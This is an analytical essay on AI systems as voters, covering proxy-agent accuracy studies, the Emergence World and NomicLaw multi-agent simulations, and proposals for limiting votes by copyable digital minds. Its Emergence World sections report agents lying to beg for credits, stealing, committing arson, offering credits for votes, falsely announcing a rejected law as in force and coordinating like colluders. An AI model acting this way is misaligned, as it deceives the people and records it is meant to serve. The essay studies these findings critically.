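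### AI stand-ins for particular people

A proxy agent has a harder task than an independent artificial voter because it has to predict how one particular person would vote. Yang and colleagues tried this by telling the models each student's district and interests. GPT-4's overall ranking of the projects moved closer to the students', with τ rising from 0.39 to 0.54. But GPT-4 gave more votes to each student's own district and favourite kind of project than the real students did. The students were apparently willing to support projects that mainly helped other people.

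Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, ran a much larger test, using data from 1,991 Chilean, 843 French and 434 Brazilian adults who had repeatedly chosen between two policy proposals. Models from three open-weight families received a profile of each person and made the same choices. In the main Chilean comparison, they matched the person's choice 51 to 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. On a smaller set of Chilean choices, the models matched 53 to 61%, but predicting that everyone would choose the more popular proposal matched 68%. The simulated voters also varied far too little, showing only 0.4 to 10.5% of the variation among the real people.

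Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Swapping the positions of the two proposals changed between 12% and 31% of the choices. In Chile, some prompts gave the person's place on a left–right scale only as a number. With these prompts, one model, Qwen3-32B, tended to reverse the division between left and right, and the correlation between the human and simulated divisions was −0.44. Labelling the ends of the scale "extreme left" and "extreme right" raised the correlation to +0.41, but the share of individual choices that the model predicted correctly rose by only about four percentage points.

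These were fairly small models working from a short profile. Models do better after training on people's actual choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trained models on Brazilians' choices between proposals from the presidential candidates Lula and Bolsonaro. The models correctly predicted 65 to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where knowing which candidate somebody supports is little help.

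Even this accuracy could distort results when change requires a supermajority, because random errors then favour the status quo. Suppose each proxy is right 70% of the time and its errors are random. If 75% of people support a constitutional change, only 60% of the proxies will vote for it (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3), so it fails if it needs two thirds.

In Anthis and colleagues' preregistered budget experiment, each of the 746 participants tried three procedures in random order. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 when a single AI decided the budget. Perceived fairness did not differ significantly between the first two procedures.

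Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately. Their ratings of its accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction between speaking for themselves and using an agent, so more accurate agents might not close that gap. Some people said they missed control over the discussion. Others found it hard to keep up with the AI agents when speaking for themselves.

Participants' preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves, and by 13.9 points when an agent joined for them. The researchers considered the task too simple to reveal much about changes in the groups' final budgets. Their simulations give a better idea of how much an agent can achieve. In 6,000 discussions between five agents, the final budget was 75% the same as the one an agent's simulated owner wanted. Budgets on the same topic from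 groups without that agent were about 69% the same, so having an agent in the discussion increased the similarity by about six percentage points.

Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, proposes giving every citizen an agent that reads and votes on every bill. Citizens would choose how much freedom to give their agents and could step in at any time. This would let them decide every law themselves, which is impractical today because nobody has time to read every bill. Lavi assumes that engineers will have fixed errors and bias, a large assumption given the results above. Lavi worries more that the public could be manipulated, that people could lose privacy, and that the leaders who would have to introduce the system would lose power by doing so.

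In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that they would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions even if the models were perfectly accurate. They say that some parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves and that people shouldn't automate these. They also think that a society with deep moral disagreement and unequal power needs fair and transparent procedures to reconcile competing interests. They would instead use language models to improve public debate and help citizens hold leaders to account.

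The strength of this objection depends partly on what proxies would replace. Someone who lets an agent vote instead of studying the question gives something up, but many people don't take part at all. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that when the fund manager Vanguard let small investors choose a policy for voting their shares, only 2% of those eligible did. When investors don't choose, fund managers vote for them, often knowing little about what they want, so an agent that is right 70% of the time could well be an improvement.

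Fulay and colleagues also suggest that agents could eventually vote as investors would if they had more time and knowledge. This would make it harder to distinguish a proxy from an independent artificial voter. Investors could no longer judge an agent by whether it voted as they would have, and nobody can check how they would have voted if better informed.

### A worked example

Swiss voters and Grok provide real numbers for the model town's threshold formula. In the closest of the 48 referendums, the winning side got 50.4%. Suppose that this was the yes side, so p = 0.504. Grok voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals, so take q = 3/48 = 0.0625. The formula gives

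N/H = (0.504 − 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.0625) ≈ 0.009.

About nine such agents for every 1,000 human voters would be enough to tie the vote and defeat the proposal. If 84.1% of people had voted yes, the largest winning share among the 48, it would take about 780 agents for every 1,000 human voters.

The calculation assumes that every agent votes, that the people vote as they did without the agents, and that a simple majority decides, although amendments to the Swiss constitution also need a majority of the cantons. It also assumes that 6.25% of the agents support each proposal. This is unrealistic if they are all copies of Grok, which would probably all vote the same way because the experiment used settings meant to make each model repeat its answers. The copies would all oppose 45 of the 48 proposals (q = 0), and eight agents per 1,000 voters would be enough to tie the closest vote. Because they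 would all support the other three (q = 1), no number of agents could defeat one of those proposals if most people supported it.

The result also changes if the agents come from different companies, for example as an equal mix of the eight models that voted. In referendums where the winning side got 55% of the vote or less, the models voted with it about 64% of the time on average. If 64% of the agents supported a proposal that most people also supported, it would pass however many agents there were. But most of the models may still have opposed the winning side in some individual referendums. Some of the agreement may also come from published results in the models' training data, which wouldn't exist for a new question.

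## Emergence World: simulated societies of AI agents that vote on their own laws

The models in the Swiss and Zurich experiments voted alone, on proposals that people had written. Agents in a real electorate could also propose laws, lobby each other and live with the results. Emergence AI, a New York company that builds AI agents for businesses, simulated this in 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five worlds, each with ten agents that governed themselves for 15 days. The worlds had the same rules and characters, and differed only in the language models behind the characters.

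### How the agents governed themselves

Four of the worlds used a single model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents.

Agents steadily lost energy and died if they ran out. Recharging cost credits, which they earned mainly by winning grants that their peers voted on. They could also give credits to one another or steal them. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the software made all three possible.

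Any agent could propose a law at the town hall, and it passed if at least 70% of all the agents supported it. The proposer counted as a supporter, so a proposal in a world of ten agents needed six more votes. Laws could amend the constitution, add tools, or create or remove agents. Agents had instructions to weigh the pros and cons and not vote for everything.

The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World*, a shorter account on the company's website. They cover punches, thefts and arson.

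| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 55–85% in favour |
| Grok | 183 | 0 (all dead in about four days) | few proposals, most votes in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within seven days) | no votes |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | the most votes, about 55% in favour |

Akkil and colleagues count only 237 violations in the mixed world. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on them. Since the threshold for passing a proposal was a share of all the agents, their failure to vote was enough to defeat every proposal.

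### How far agents of one model agreed

The Claude agents cast about 325 votes for proposals and seven against, which Emergence AI describes as a rubber-stamp dynamic. On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. By the end they had added 32 articles to a constitution that began with five.

The vote count may understate disagreement. A proposal passed as soon as it had six extra votes, so a slow opponent might never have voted, and not voting hurt a proposal as much as voting against it. But slowness alone can't explain why 98% of votes were in favour. If one of the nine other agents had opposed each proposal and voted as promptly as the rest, only about 90% would have been.

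This agreement is surprising because some agents had instructions to cause disagreement. The conflict mediator was supposed to challenge others publicly whenever they agreed too easily, and the risk researcher was supposed to propose controversial laws. The agents' roles seem to have affected their proposals more than their votes.

The Gemini agents also shared a model, yet between 15% and 45% of their votes were against proposals. Models from different companies give similar answers to surveys, but even copies of one model can disagree once they have different roles and memories. If a town admitted a thousand copies of a model, they could vote as a bloc or split, depending partly on the model.

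### Voting in the mixed world

While all ten agents in the mixed world were alive, no two models together had the seven votes needed to pass a law, so every law needed votes from agents of at least three of the four models. That helps explain why laws were harder to pass, but not why agents voted against so many of them.

The overall figures suggest that some agents voted differently than they would have among copies of themselves. Suppose the Claude agents had still voted in favour 98% of the time, the Gemini and Grok agents had done so at least 55% of the time, and the GPT-5-mini agents had still not voted. If the agents who voted did so equally often, at least 66% of the votes would have been in favour. The actual share was about 55%, even though the two Claude agents were the most active in this world, which should have raised the share further. Perhaps the GPT-5-mini agents began to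 vote and opposed most proposals, or perhaps the proposals were more divisive. In either case, the agents' voting records in their own worlds would have been poor predictors of the votes in this one.

This is to be expected because a language model's answer depends on its prompt. At every turn, the software gave each agent a prompt containing its memories, summaries of its conversations and a list of its friends and rivals, so two copies of Claude with different neighbours received different prompts. The neighbours also wrote many of the proposals, so even an agent whose values never changed could support most laws in one world and oppose most in another.

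*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* provides separate evidence that being in a group changes how agents behave. Across repeated trials, agents frequently conformed or coordinated in ways that resembled collusion, although nobody had instructed them to do either.

The model town's threshold formula treats q, the artificial voters' level of support, as fixed. If q depends on who else votes, a town can't measure it by testing the agents separately. It would need a trial vote with the same mix of agents and people as the real electorate.

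### The changed conduct of the Claude agents

The evidence is thin for Emergence AI's stronger claim that peaceful Claude agents adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed world and that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. The two Claude agents committed three violations in 8,168 actions, all by Kade, the risk researcher. A Gemini agent called Flora had twice burned down both Kade's home and the library. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice.

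Kade committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude world. At its mixed-world rate, it would have committed about 1.3 on average, and none about a quarter of the time by chance. The Claude world also had no arsonists, so Kade never faced the same provocation there and might have retaliated if it had.

The change most relevant to voting was that Claude agents in the mixed world offered credits for votes, in four messages that the researchers examined. Such offers would have been nearly pointless in the Claude world, where almost everything passed anyway. But the researchers verified 18 messages in the Claude world in which agents begged for credits by falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other world. They verified no deception by the two Claude agents in the mixed world, though two agents had fewer chances to deceive than the ten in the Claude world.

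The Grok agents seem to have changed more. Violations made up 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed one, which Akkil and colleagues consider consistent with the influence of calmer neighbours. But the characters' roles could also explain the difference. The characters Blackbox, Anchor and Flora drove the early violence in the Grok world. In the mixed world, Gemini controlled Anchor and Flora, while Blackbox, still a Grok agent, committed nine of the ten Grok violations. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare each character across the two worlds, as they did with Kade.

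### Vote buying and votes on who belongs

Many agents tried to buy votes, but few succeeded. Agents in the Grok world made about 25 explicit offers, but the researchers could verify only two deals across all five worlds. In one, two Grok agents voted for each other's proposals without exchanging credits. In the other, an agent in the mixed world received credits for its vote but returned them and publicly rejected the deal. Vote trading can get a minority's proposals passed in the model town, but it depends on agents keeping their promises, which these agents rarely did.

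Some agents also misreported results. In the mixed world, Flora announced that an article of the constitution was in force, although the other agents had rejected it. The simulation had an official record of results that the agents couldn't alter, and a town with AI voters would need one too.

The agents could also vote on who belonged to the electorate. Emergence AI reports that Mira, a Gemini agent in the mixed world, cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports that Mira also voted to remove its partner after both had committed arson. The surviving agents later voted to create a new agent, but it never appeared. Letting voters add and remove other voters could be dangerous in an electorate that includes people, because a large enough majority could use that power to make itself permanent.

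### Limits of the simulation

Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and found the same broad pattern, but the published figures come from one representative run per world. They present their observations as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. With only ten agents, one arsonist can change a world's results. The mixed world's approval rate also covers a period in which the population fell from ten to three. If only living agents counted towards the threshold, all three remaining agents had to vote yes to pass anything.

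No people voted in Emergence World, so there is no humans-only result to compare with the agents' results. The researchers chose cheaper models over each company's best to limit the cost of the 15-day run. Emergence AI argues that agents need formally verified safeguards, so it has some interest in showing that agents misbehave.

In September 2026 the company published a follow-up with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. The Grok world again died out on the fourth day, according to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*. Agents developed their own jargon, and in the Gemini world researchers could not understand up to about 55% of the messages. People voting alongside such agents might be unable to follow the debate.

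This time the researchers also exposed the agents to shocks such as phishing and misinformation. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents accepted false information from others without checking it, gave in to social pressure and voted to "kill" another agent.

### NomicLaw: one model against ten

An earlier experiment, *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), repeated its votes more often and tested the effect of mixing models more directly. Language models played a game inspired by Nomic, in which players change the rules as they play. They responded to four legal dilemmas about AI, including a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a law, defended it and voted for exactly one proposal, which could be its own. An agent received ten points if its proposal won, and every agent received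 five if the vote was tied or undecided. All the agents could see earlier proposals, votes and scores.

The researchers used ten open models. Some games had five copies of one model, and others had one agent from each of the ten.

| Measure | Five copies of one model | Ten different models |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for its own proposal | up to 87% (Llama 2) | 3–44%, depending on the model |
| Returned a vote to an agent that had supported it | 45% | 16% |
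| Changed its vote from one round to the next | 43% | 72% |
| Moved in or out of the winning coalition | 36% | 39% |

Hota and Jokinen conclude that mixing models makes agents less self-centred and coalitions more fluid, but part of the difference comes from group size. An agent voting at random would choose itself 20% of the time in a group of five and 10% of the time in a group of ten, and it would return another agent's vote at the same rates. Group size also explains why the study found voting links more than twice as dense among copies, at 0.25 compared with 0.11. When each agent casts one vote, that density is always one divided by the number of other agents, which is 1/4 in a group of five and 1/9 in a group of ten.

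Group size doesn't explain all of the results. Llama 2's 87% is far above chance, and the gap in vote changes is about three times what random voting would produce. But the coalition-switching figures are nearly identical, so they offer little support for the claim that mixed groups have more fluid coalitions.

The scoring system gives agents another reason to vote for themselves. If all five copies do so, they tie and earn 25 points between them, whereas a clear winner earns only ten. No agent gains by switching alone, because the agent it votes for would then win with two votes. Copies of a model that tends to vote for itself can therefore keep tying, while in a mixed group a single model that votes differently can break the tie. Even so, the ten different models failed to produce a winner in a quarter of their 120 rounds.

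When a round had a winner, it was often DeepSeek-R1, which won 21 rounds, or Llama 2, which won 16. Gemma 3 and Llama 3 won one each. Llama 3 voted for itself the most of any model and Gemma 3 the least, so self-promotion alone doesn't explain the results. In an electorate with several kinds of agent, the most persuasive kind could have more influence than its number of votes suggests.

The evidence for the groups of copies is weaker because each group played only one game per dilemma. Hota and Jokinen ran six games per dilemma with the mixed group and limited their statistical tests to those games. No people played in either kind of game, so the results can't show whether human voters would affect the agents the same way other models did.

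Claude agents in Emergence World overwhelmingly supported each other's laws, while in NomicLaw, copies of some models mostly voted each for its own proposal. The voting rules may explain the difference, since agents in Emergence World could approve every proposal they liked and those in NomicLaw had to choose one. If five copies propose nearly the same law, each can vote for its own version without disagreeing about policy. Hota and Jokinen did not test whether the proposals differed in substance, so many of the self-votes could have come from copies that agreed with each other.

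## Votes for minds that can be copied and designed

In the Emergence World simulation, the survivors voted to create a new agent, but it never appeared. Outside a simulation, anyone with enough computers can run many copies of an AI system, and each starts with the same values. If each copy had a vote, someone could change both the number of artificial voters and their values between elections.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider what would follow if some artificial agents were digital minds, machines with conscious experiences and desires that can reason and decide for themselves. They propose that two beings who function in the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whether they are made of neurons or chips and whether they were born or built. But if digital minds have equal status and each gets one vote, whoever can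 pay for enough hardware can buy a majority. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that once people can "mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause", a society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds. They offer this tentatively, as one of a long list of propositions for discussion.

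Equal moral status may not entail an equal vote. A ten-year-old and a foreign tourist have the same moral status as a 40-year-old citizen, and neither can vote. Bostrom and Shulman accept that beings of equal status can deserve different treatment. The dilemma therefore arises only for societies that have decided to let digital minds vote. A state could avoid it by giving them no votes, but whether that would wrong them is a separate question.

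Making a million voters helps their maker only if they vote reliably. Even the Gemini agents that shared a world often voted against one another's proposals, so someone who wanted a bloc would have to train the minds for it and test them, as well as copy them.

### How quickly a majority could change hands

Suppose a country has a million human voters and 1,000 digital minds that all want the same thing. Their number doubles at regular intervals.

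| Doublings | Digital minds | Share of the electorate | What they can do if they all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.1% | decide only near-ties |
| 7 | 128,000 | 11% | defeat a measure that 55% of humans support |
| 10 | 1,024,000 | 51% | pass anything that needs a simple majority |
| 11 | 2,048,000 | 67.2% | pass anything that needs two thirds |
| 14 | 16,384,000 | 94% | pass anything that needs nine tenths |

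Requiring a two-thirds majority delays the digital minds by only one doubling of their population. Requiring nine-tenths delays them by four doublings, but it would make ordinary government nearly impossible in the meantime.

How long a doubling takes depends on hardware supply. Shulman and Bostrom expect the number of minds to grow exponentially or faster until it reaches some other limit. The country would have a decade to respond if each doubling took a year. With monthly doublings, the minds would go from 11% of the electorate to a majority in three months, quite possibly between two elections.

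### Limits on creation

To judge whether a restriction on digital minds is fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask whether people would accept it for themselves in the same position. Suppose anyone could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a biochemical reactor. A household that had one every five minutes would have about 105,000 children a year. The welfare state would soon go bankrupt, so lawmakers would probably ration births. They could issue a limited number of permits or require parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs.

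A bond solves the welfare problem better than the voting problem. The size of the bond rises with the cost of supporting a child, and Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to cost far less to support than people. A rich party could post bonds for 100,000 digital minds, look after them well and still win the election with their votes.

Permits limit the numbers directly. To keep digital minds to 10% of the electorate, a country with a million human voters could admit about 111,000. It would then have to decide who gets the places. An auction would favour the rich, and a lottery would favour whoever entered the most copies. Someone who entered 10,000 copies against 1,000 other applicants could expect about 91% of the places.

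Either system needs enforcement. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to be able to monitor any hardware that could house such minds, including privately owned computers. To limit the loss of privacy, they suggest using a digital mind as an inspector that would search everything, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories. They concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

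A state that cared only about votes could limit the number of new voters it registers without restricting the computers that run digital minds. But the number of digital minds without votes would then grow, and politicians would have little reason to care how anyone treated them.

A voting age would be hard to set for digital minds, which Shulman and Bostrom think could probably run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 18 years in under a week, so a voting age of 18 in subjective years would barely delay its vote. A wait of 18 calendar years would feel to the same mind like 18,000 years.

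Some people would break the limits. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law could restrict the political power of illegally made copies, which would remove one reason to make them. The restriction would also penalise the copies for a crime their maker committed.

### Sharing one vote among copies

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest leaving people and digital minds free to copy themselves, but requiring anyone who does to share their voting power with the copy. This would remove the political reward for copying. They don't say how the sharing would work, and the details matter a good deal.

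Suppose a digital mind called Ada makes a copy, Ben. Ben later makes two copies of himself, first Cleo and then Dan. The four could share one vote equally, or each parent could give half of its remaining share to each new copy.

| | One vote each | One vote shared equally | Half handed on at each copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Ben | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Dan | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
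| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The total stays at one vote under both sharing rules, so nobody can win an election by copying themselves. With equal shares, however, Ada loses influence every time Ben copies himself, and she cannot stop him. If a thief stole Ada's software and ran 999 copies, her share would fall to a thousandth of a vote. To prevent this, the law would have to exclude stolen copies from the count, which again penalises them for somebody else's crime.

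Giving each new copy half of its original's vote protects Ada from Ben's decisions, but Dan starts with an eighth of a vote because of choices others made before he existed. After ten generations, a new copy would have 1/1,024 of a vote. Human parents give up none of their vote when a child turns 18, and few people would accept a law that gave citizens less say because they came from a large family. Shulman and Bostrom would answer that human families grow slowly, and that people would change the law if families grew quickly.

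Deletion causes problems for both rules. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour frequently deleting obsolete minds and running the newest edition on their hardware. If Dan's share goes back to Ben when someone deletes Dan, Ben gains from the deletion. If the share disappears, a population with rapid turnover will soon have hardly any votes left. If Dan's replacement inherits the share, the owner of the hardware decides who gets it.

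Copies that share one vote lose the most influence when they agree. If Ada's family divides two against two, its votes cancel out whether each member has a quarter of a vote or a whole one. If all four agree, they count as one voter instead of four. People who fear blocs want this result, but the four may agree because they share a real interest. For example, they might all oppose a law that let their owner delete them without notice, because each could lose its own life.

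Neither rule covers a mind that isn't a copy of its creator. If an engineer designs 1,000 new minds and shares her vote with them, each gets less than a thousandth of a vote. In most places, a company has no vote to share. It could also make every mind slightly different and register each one as an original.

### When a copy becomes someone new

A rule for copies therefore has to define what counts as a copy. Shulman and Bostrom note that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. In a later paper, they point out that two instances of an AI could be more closely related than a person is to her much younger self. A copy that started running an hour ago probably has more in common with its original than a woman of 60 has with herself at 20, yet the law treats the woman as one person throughout. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related instances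 might likewise share some rights and responsibilities, such as intellectual property or a reputation.

The comparison gives only limited support for having copies share a vote. The woman at 20 and the woman at 60 never exist at the same time, so their interests can't conflict in one election. Copies that exist at the same time could have conflicting interests, for example if they work for different employers and one employer treats its workers badly.

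The simplest way to decide when copies count as separate voters is to set a waiting period. Copies might share one vote for ten years after they part, and then have one each. A maker could still start a new batch every year, and from the tenth year onwards a batch would qualify annually. The rule would slow the growth in votes without stopping it, but other voters would have ten years' notice. Officials would also have to exclude any time a copy had spent switched off, or the maker could keep thousands of identical minds in storage until they qualified.

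Alternatively, examiners could test how differently two copies think, and make them share a vote if they are too similar. A maker could get around this by giving the copies different tastes in music but the same opinions on tax. If the examiners tested political opinions instead, two copies that had honestly reached the same view after very different lives would still share a vote, while a copy that changed its mind would get a full vote. States don't apply such a test to identical twins, who each get a vote whether or not they disagree.

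Tracing ancestry would also miss the similarity between models from rival companies, which gave much the same answers to Barmettler's Swiss survey. A rule about copies would still give each of those models a full vote.

The date seems the hardest of these tests to cheat, but it only works if there is also a limit on how many minds anyone may start in a year.

### Less weight for voters who think alike

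A society could ignore ancestry and give less weight to any voters who resemble one another. Statistics offers a way to calculate how much less. If n voters' opinions have an average correlation of r with each other, together they provide as much independent information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

voters with unrelated opinions. A thousand copies with a correlation of 0.99 count as about 1.01 voters. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about ten.

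The formula would reduce people's voting power just as much. If 400,000 supporters of a political party had opinions with a correlation of only 0.1, they would also count as about ten voters. Applying the formula to everyone would shift power to people with unusual opinions, and a society would need some reason other than similarity to apply it only to machines.

Tanasoca (2019), in *Against Bot Democracy*, helps show where discounting makes sense by considering how a person should weigh other people's claims when forming her own opinion. In her example, 20 scientists run the same experiment and report to a team leader, but one of them, Jim, plays poker on his phone and copies the report of his mentor, Kate. The leader should count Kate's report and ignore Jim's, because his contains no new evidence. In a second version, Jim and Kate watch the same test tube but write separate reports. Both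 reports then deserve some weight, though less than those of scientists who watched their own test tubes.

A thousand copies of a digital mind that read the same briefing and reach the same conclusion by the same steps are like Jim with his phone. Copies that have spent years in different jobs are more like Jim and Kate at the test tube. A voter who hears from a thousand copies during a campaign has reason to ask which case applies.

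People have already exploited this kind of double-counting. Tanasoca describes how some governments paid for new campaign groups to bury the reports that independent groups sent to United Nations reviews of the governments' human rights records. The new groups sent numerous reports of their own, many of them identical. Automated accounts use the same tactic on social media.

But she doesn't extend the argument to voting. She accepts that everyone should have an equal vote on decisions that affect them, and she notes that elections withstand this kind of dependence better than individuals do when deciding what to believe. I think she is right to treat voting differently. A vote is partly a judgement about what would work, and a thousand identical judgements may be little better evidence than one. But a vote also protects the voter's own interests. If a law would cut off the power to a thousand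 digital minds, all of them stand to lose, however alike they are.

Weighting votes by similarity would be easy to game as well. Suppose officials compared how voters had answered 20 questions. A maker could have its copies vote at random on 19 of them and the same way on the one it cared about. Any two copies would then agree on 52.5% of the questions on average, compared with 50% for two voters who answered every question at random. Officials would also have to know how each person had voted, which would end the secret ballot.

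### Fake voters and real ones

The supermajority rule that protected people in the model town comes from research on fake and duplicate accounts in online communities. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, derive its threshold from the worst case. Let s be the share of votes that may be fake. If every fake supports a change, the change should still need half of the genuine votes, which are 1 − s of the total. The threshold is therefore

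s + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2 + s/2.

At s = 0.2, the threshold is 60%. If 200 of 1,000 voters are fake, a change needs 601 votes. Even if all the fakes vote for it, at least 401 of the 800 genuine voters, a majority, must also support it.

If the fakes oppose a change, the genuine voters have to supply all 601 votes themselves, which means just over 75% of them. The required share of genuine voters is (1 + s)/(2(1 − s)). It reaches 100% when s is one third, which is why the model town's agents could block even unanimous humans once there was one agent for every two humans. In a community with 800 genuine voters, doubling the fakes from 200 to 400 raises their share of the total from 20% to that one-third threshold.

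The rule depends on an accurate estimate of s, which Shahaf and colleagues suggest making by checking a random sample of voters. Suppose a community of 1,000 voters sets the threshold at 60%, but 300 of the voters are fake. If all the fake voters back a change, it can pass with the support of 301 of the 700 genuine voters, or 43%.

All of this requires a status quo to fall back on. Shahaf and colleagues cite earlier research showing that, without one, the only rule that gives nobody a reason to create fakes is to adopt an option if the vote for it is unanimous and otherwise pick a winner at random. Meir, Talmon and colleagues (2022) rely on the status quo even more in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Low Voter Turnout*, where their mechanism adds virtual votes for it when turnout is low.

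Favouring the status quo is reasonable when the extra voters are fake, because fake accounts have no interests and ignoring them wrongs nobody. But a digital mind of equal standing is a real voter. If officials count it as genuine, s is zero and a simple majority is enough. If they treat it as a fake, the threshold protects people from the minds but does nothing for the minds. Suppose existing law lets owners delete digital minds at will. Under the 60% rule, that law would stand until most humans voted to repeal it, whatever the minds wanted.

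A country can still use the formula to calculate what guarantee a given threshold gives its human voters, but the formula doesn't justify giving them one. Requiring a majority in each group would at least treat both groups alike. The original result applies more directly to a proxy agent that votes twice on behalf of the same owner, because the second vote really is fake.

### Voters designed to protect people

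The remedies so far limit the number of digital minds or the weight of their votes. Shulman and Bostrom also consider choosing the minds' values. They suggest that people could create a supermajority of digital minds that live well and want to preserve protections for humans. These minds would uphold the relevant laws and design successors that share this commitment.

They might protect a division of resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than people can, and giving 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing should find the third policy about 99.99% as good as the second. Ordinary people might find it more than 90% as good as the first, because digital minds could make the economy so much larger. If the economy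 grew a millionfold, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times the size of today's entire economy.

The division of resources in this outcome is about as far as possible from what human voters would probably have chosen by themselves, but people might not mind the difference much. Even an enormous divergence can therefore do people little harm if there are enough resources for everyone.

The 90% figure is the weak point. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain how they reach it. They probably reason that people who already live extremely well gain little from having more. But the same critique notes that Bostrom had questioned this in an earlier paper, suggesting that people in such a future might find new and very expensive ways to improve their lives. They would then feel the loss of the other 99.99%.

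Shulman and Bostrom regard describing a good division as easier than keeping it in place when people are a tiny minority. A designed majority could gradually fail to maintain it. If 1% of the minds still committed to protecting people lost that commitment in each generation, and none regained it, fewer than half would still have it after 69 generations. With a new generation every month, that would take less than six years.

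Exact copying would prevent the drift. Bostrom and Shulman mention that people could make an institution extremely stable by copying minds committed to enforcing minority rights. They add that the same technique could preserve a tyranny. They advise against making too many permanent choices early on, and creating a majority that can never change its mind would be one.

Shulman and Bostrom themselves also raise a moral objection. If designers choose the minds' preferences so that the minds will agree to an arrangement, their consent looks manufactured. Many people would object to parents who altered a child's genes to make the child loyal to them. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a child has a natural default that parents could leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a machine some preferences. A digital mind could also be free of the inner conflict that a person with implanted loyalties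 might suffer, especially if its preference for protecting humans was undemanding and left it free to live its own life.

Schwitzgebel's (2025) argument in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* applies to designed voters, though the paper doesn't discuss voting. His main example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro, who is devoted to the girl she serves and perfectly content. Schwitzgebel argues that making Klara would be an atrocity, because her makers gave her the intelligence of a person without the ability to value herself as an equal. He thinks a person should be able to reject her designers' values and rebel against oppression, which an AI system that people can always rely on to serve human interests can't do. He concludes that no AI with humanlike moral standing should be that reliable.

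The voters that Shulman and Bostrom imagine are a milder case than Klara. They have one fixed commitment, to leave people 0.01% of an enormous economy, and are otherwise free. A self-respecting mind might well agree to that, and Schwitzgebel could accept the agreement if the minds reached it for themselves. In earlier work he argued that AI persons should have a long period to explore their values, as children do. But he rules out guaranteeing their agreement in advance, which is the purpose of designing these voters.

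Schwitzgebel's objection also weakens the reply about defaults. Programmers may have to give a mind some values, but they can choose how open it is to revising them. Bostrom and Shulman partly agree, warning that engineered consent doesn't reliably protect an AI's interests. Schwitzgebel allows exceptions in extreme cases, such as creating a single obedient superintelligence if nothing else could save humanity, but a permanent majority of minds that can't reconsider their values would be a much larger exception.

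The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) goes further and argues that nobody has a right to set another person's basic purposes, even the purpose of living freely. This counts against making digital persons at all, and if none were made, the question of whether to give them votes would not arise.

If designers create voters who can't change their minds, it would be more honest to call their votes a constitutional lock than consent. Such a lock might still be worth having, because people who will soon be outnumbered have good reason to want one, and a written constitution needs somebody willing to enforce it. But the votes wouldn't show that these voters accept the arrangement, because they would have voted the same way under a cruel one.

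### The maker's hold on a bloc

A company that can retrain agents that are already running can change how every copy votes without adding any voters. Suppose the model town, where 55% of the 10,000 humans want a swimming pool, also has 2,000 agents. If 45% of the agents support the pool, it gets 6,400 of the 12,000 votes and passes. If their maker retrains them and their support falls to 10%, the pool gets 5,700 votes and fails.

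Companies already revise the values of their models centrally. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found that the new one drops the sections on loving humanity and being curious. The rewrite also moved a principle about controlling and reporting side effects down to a level where users can override it.

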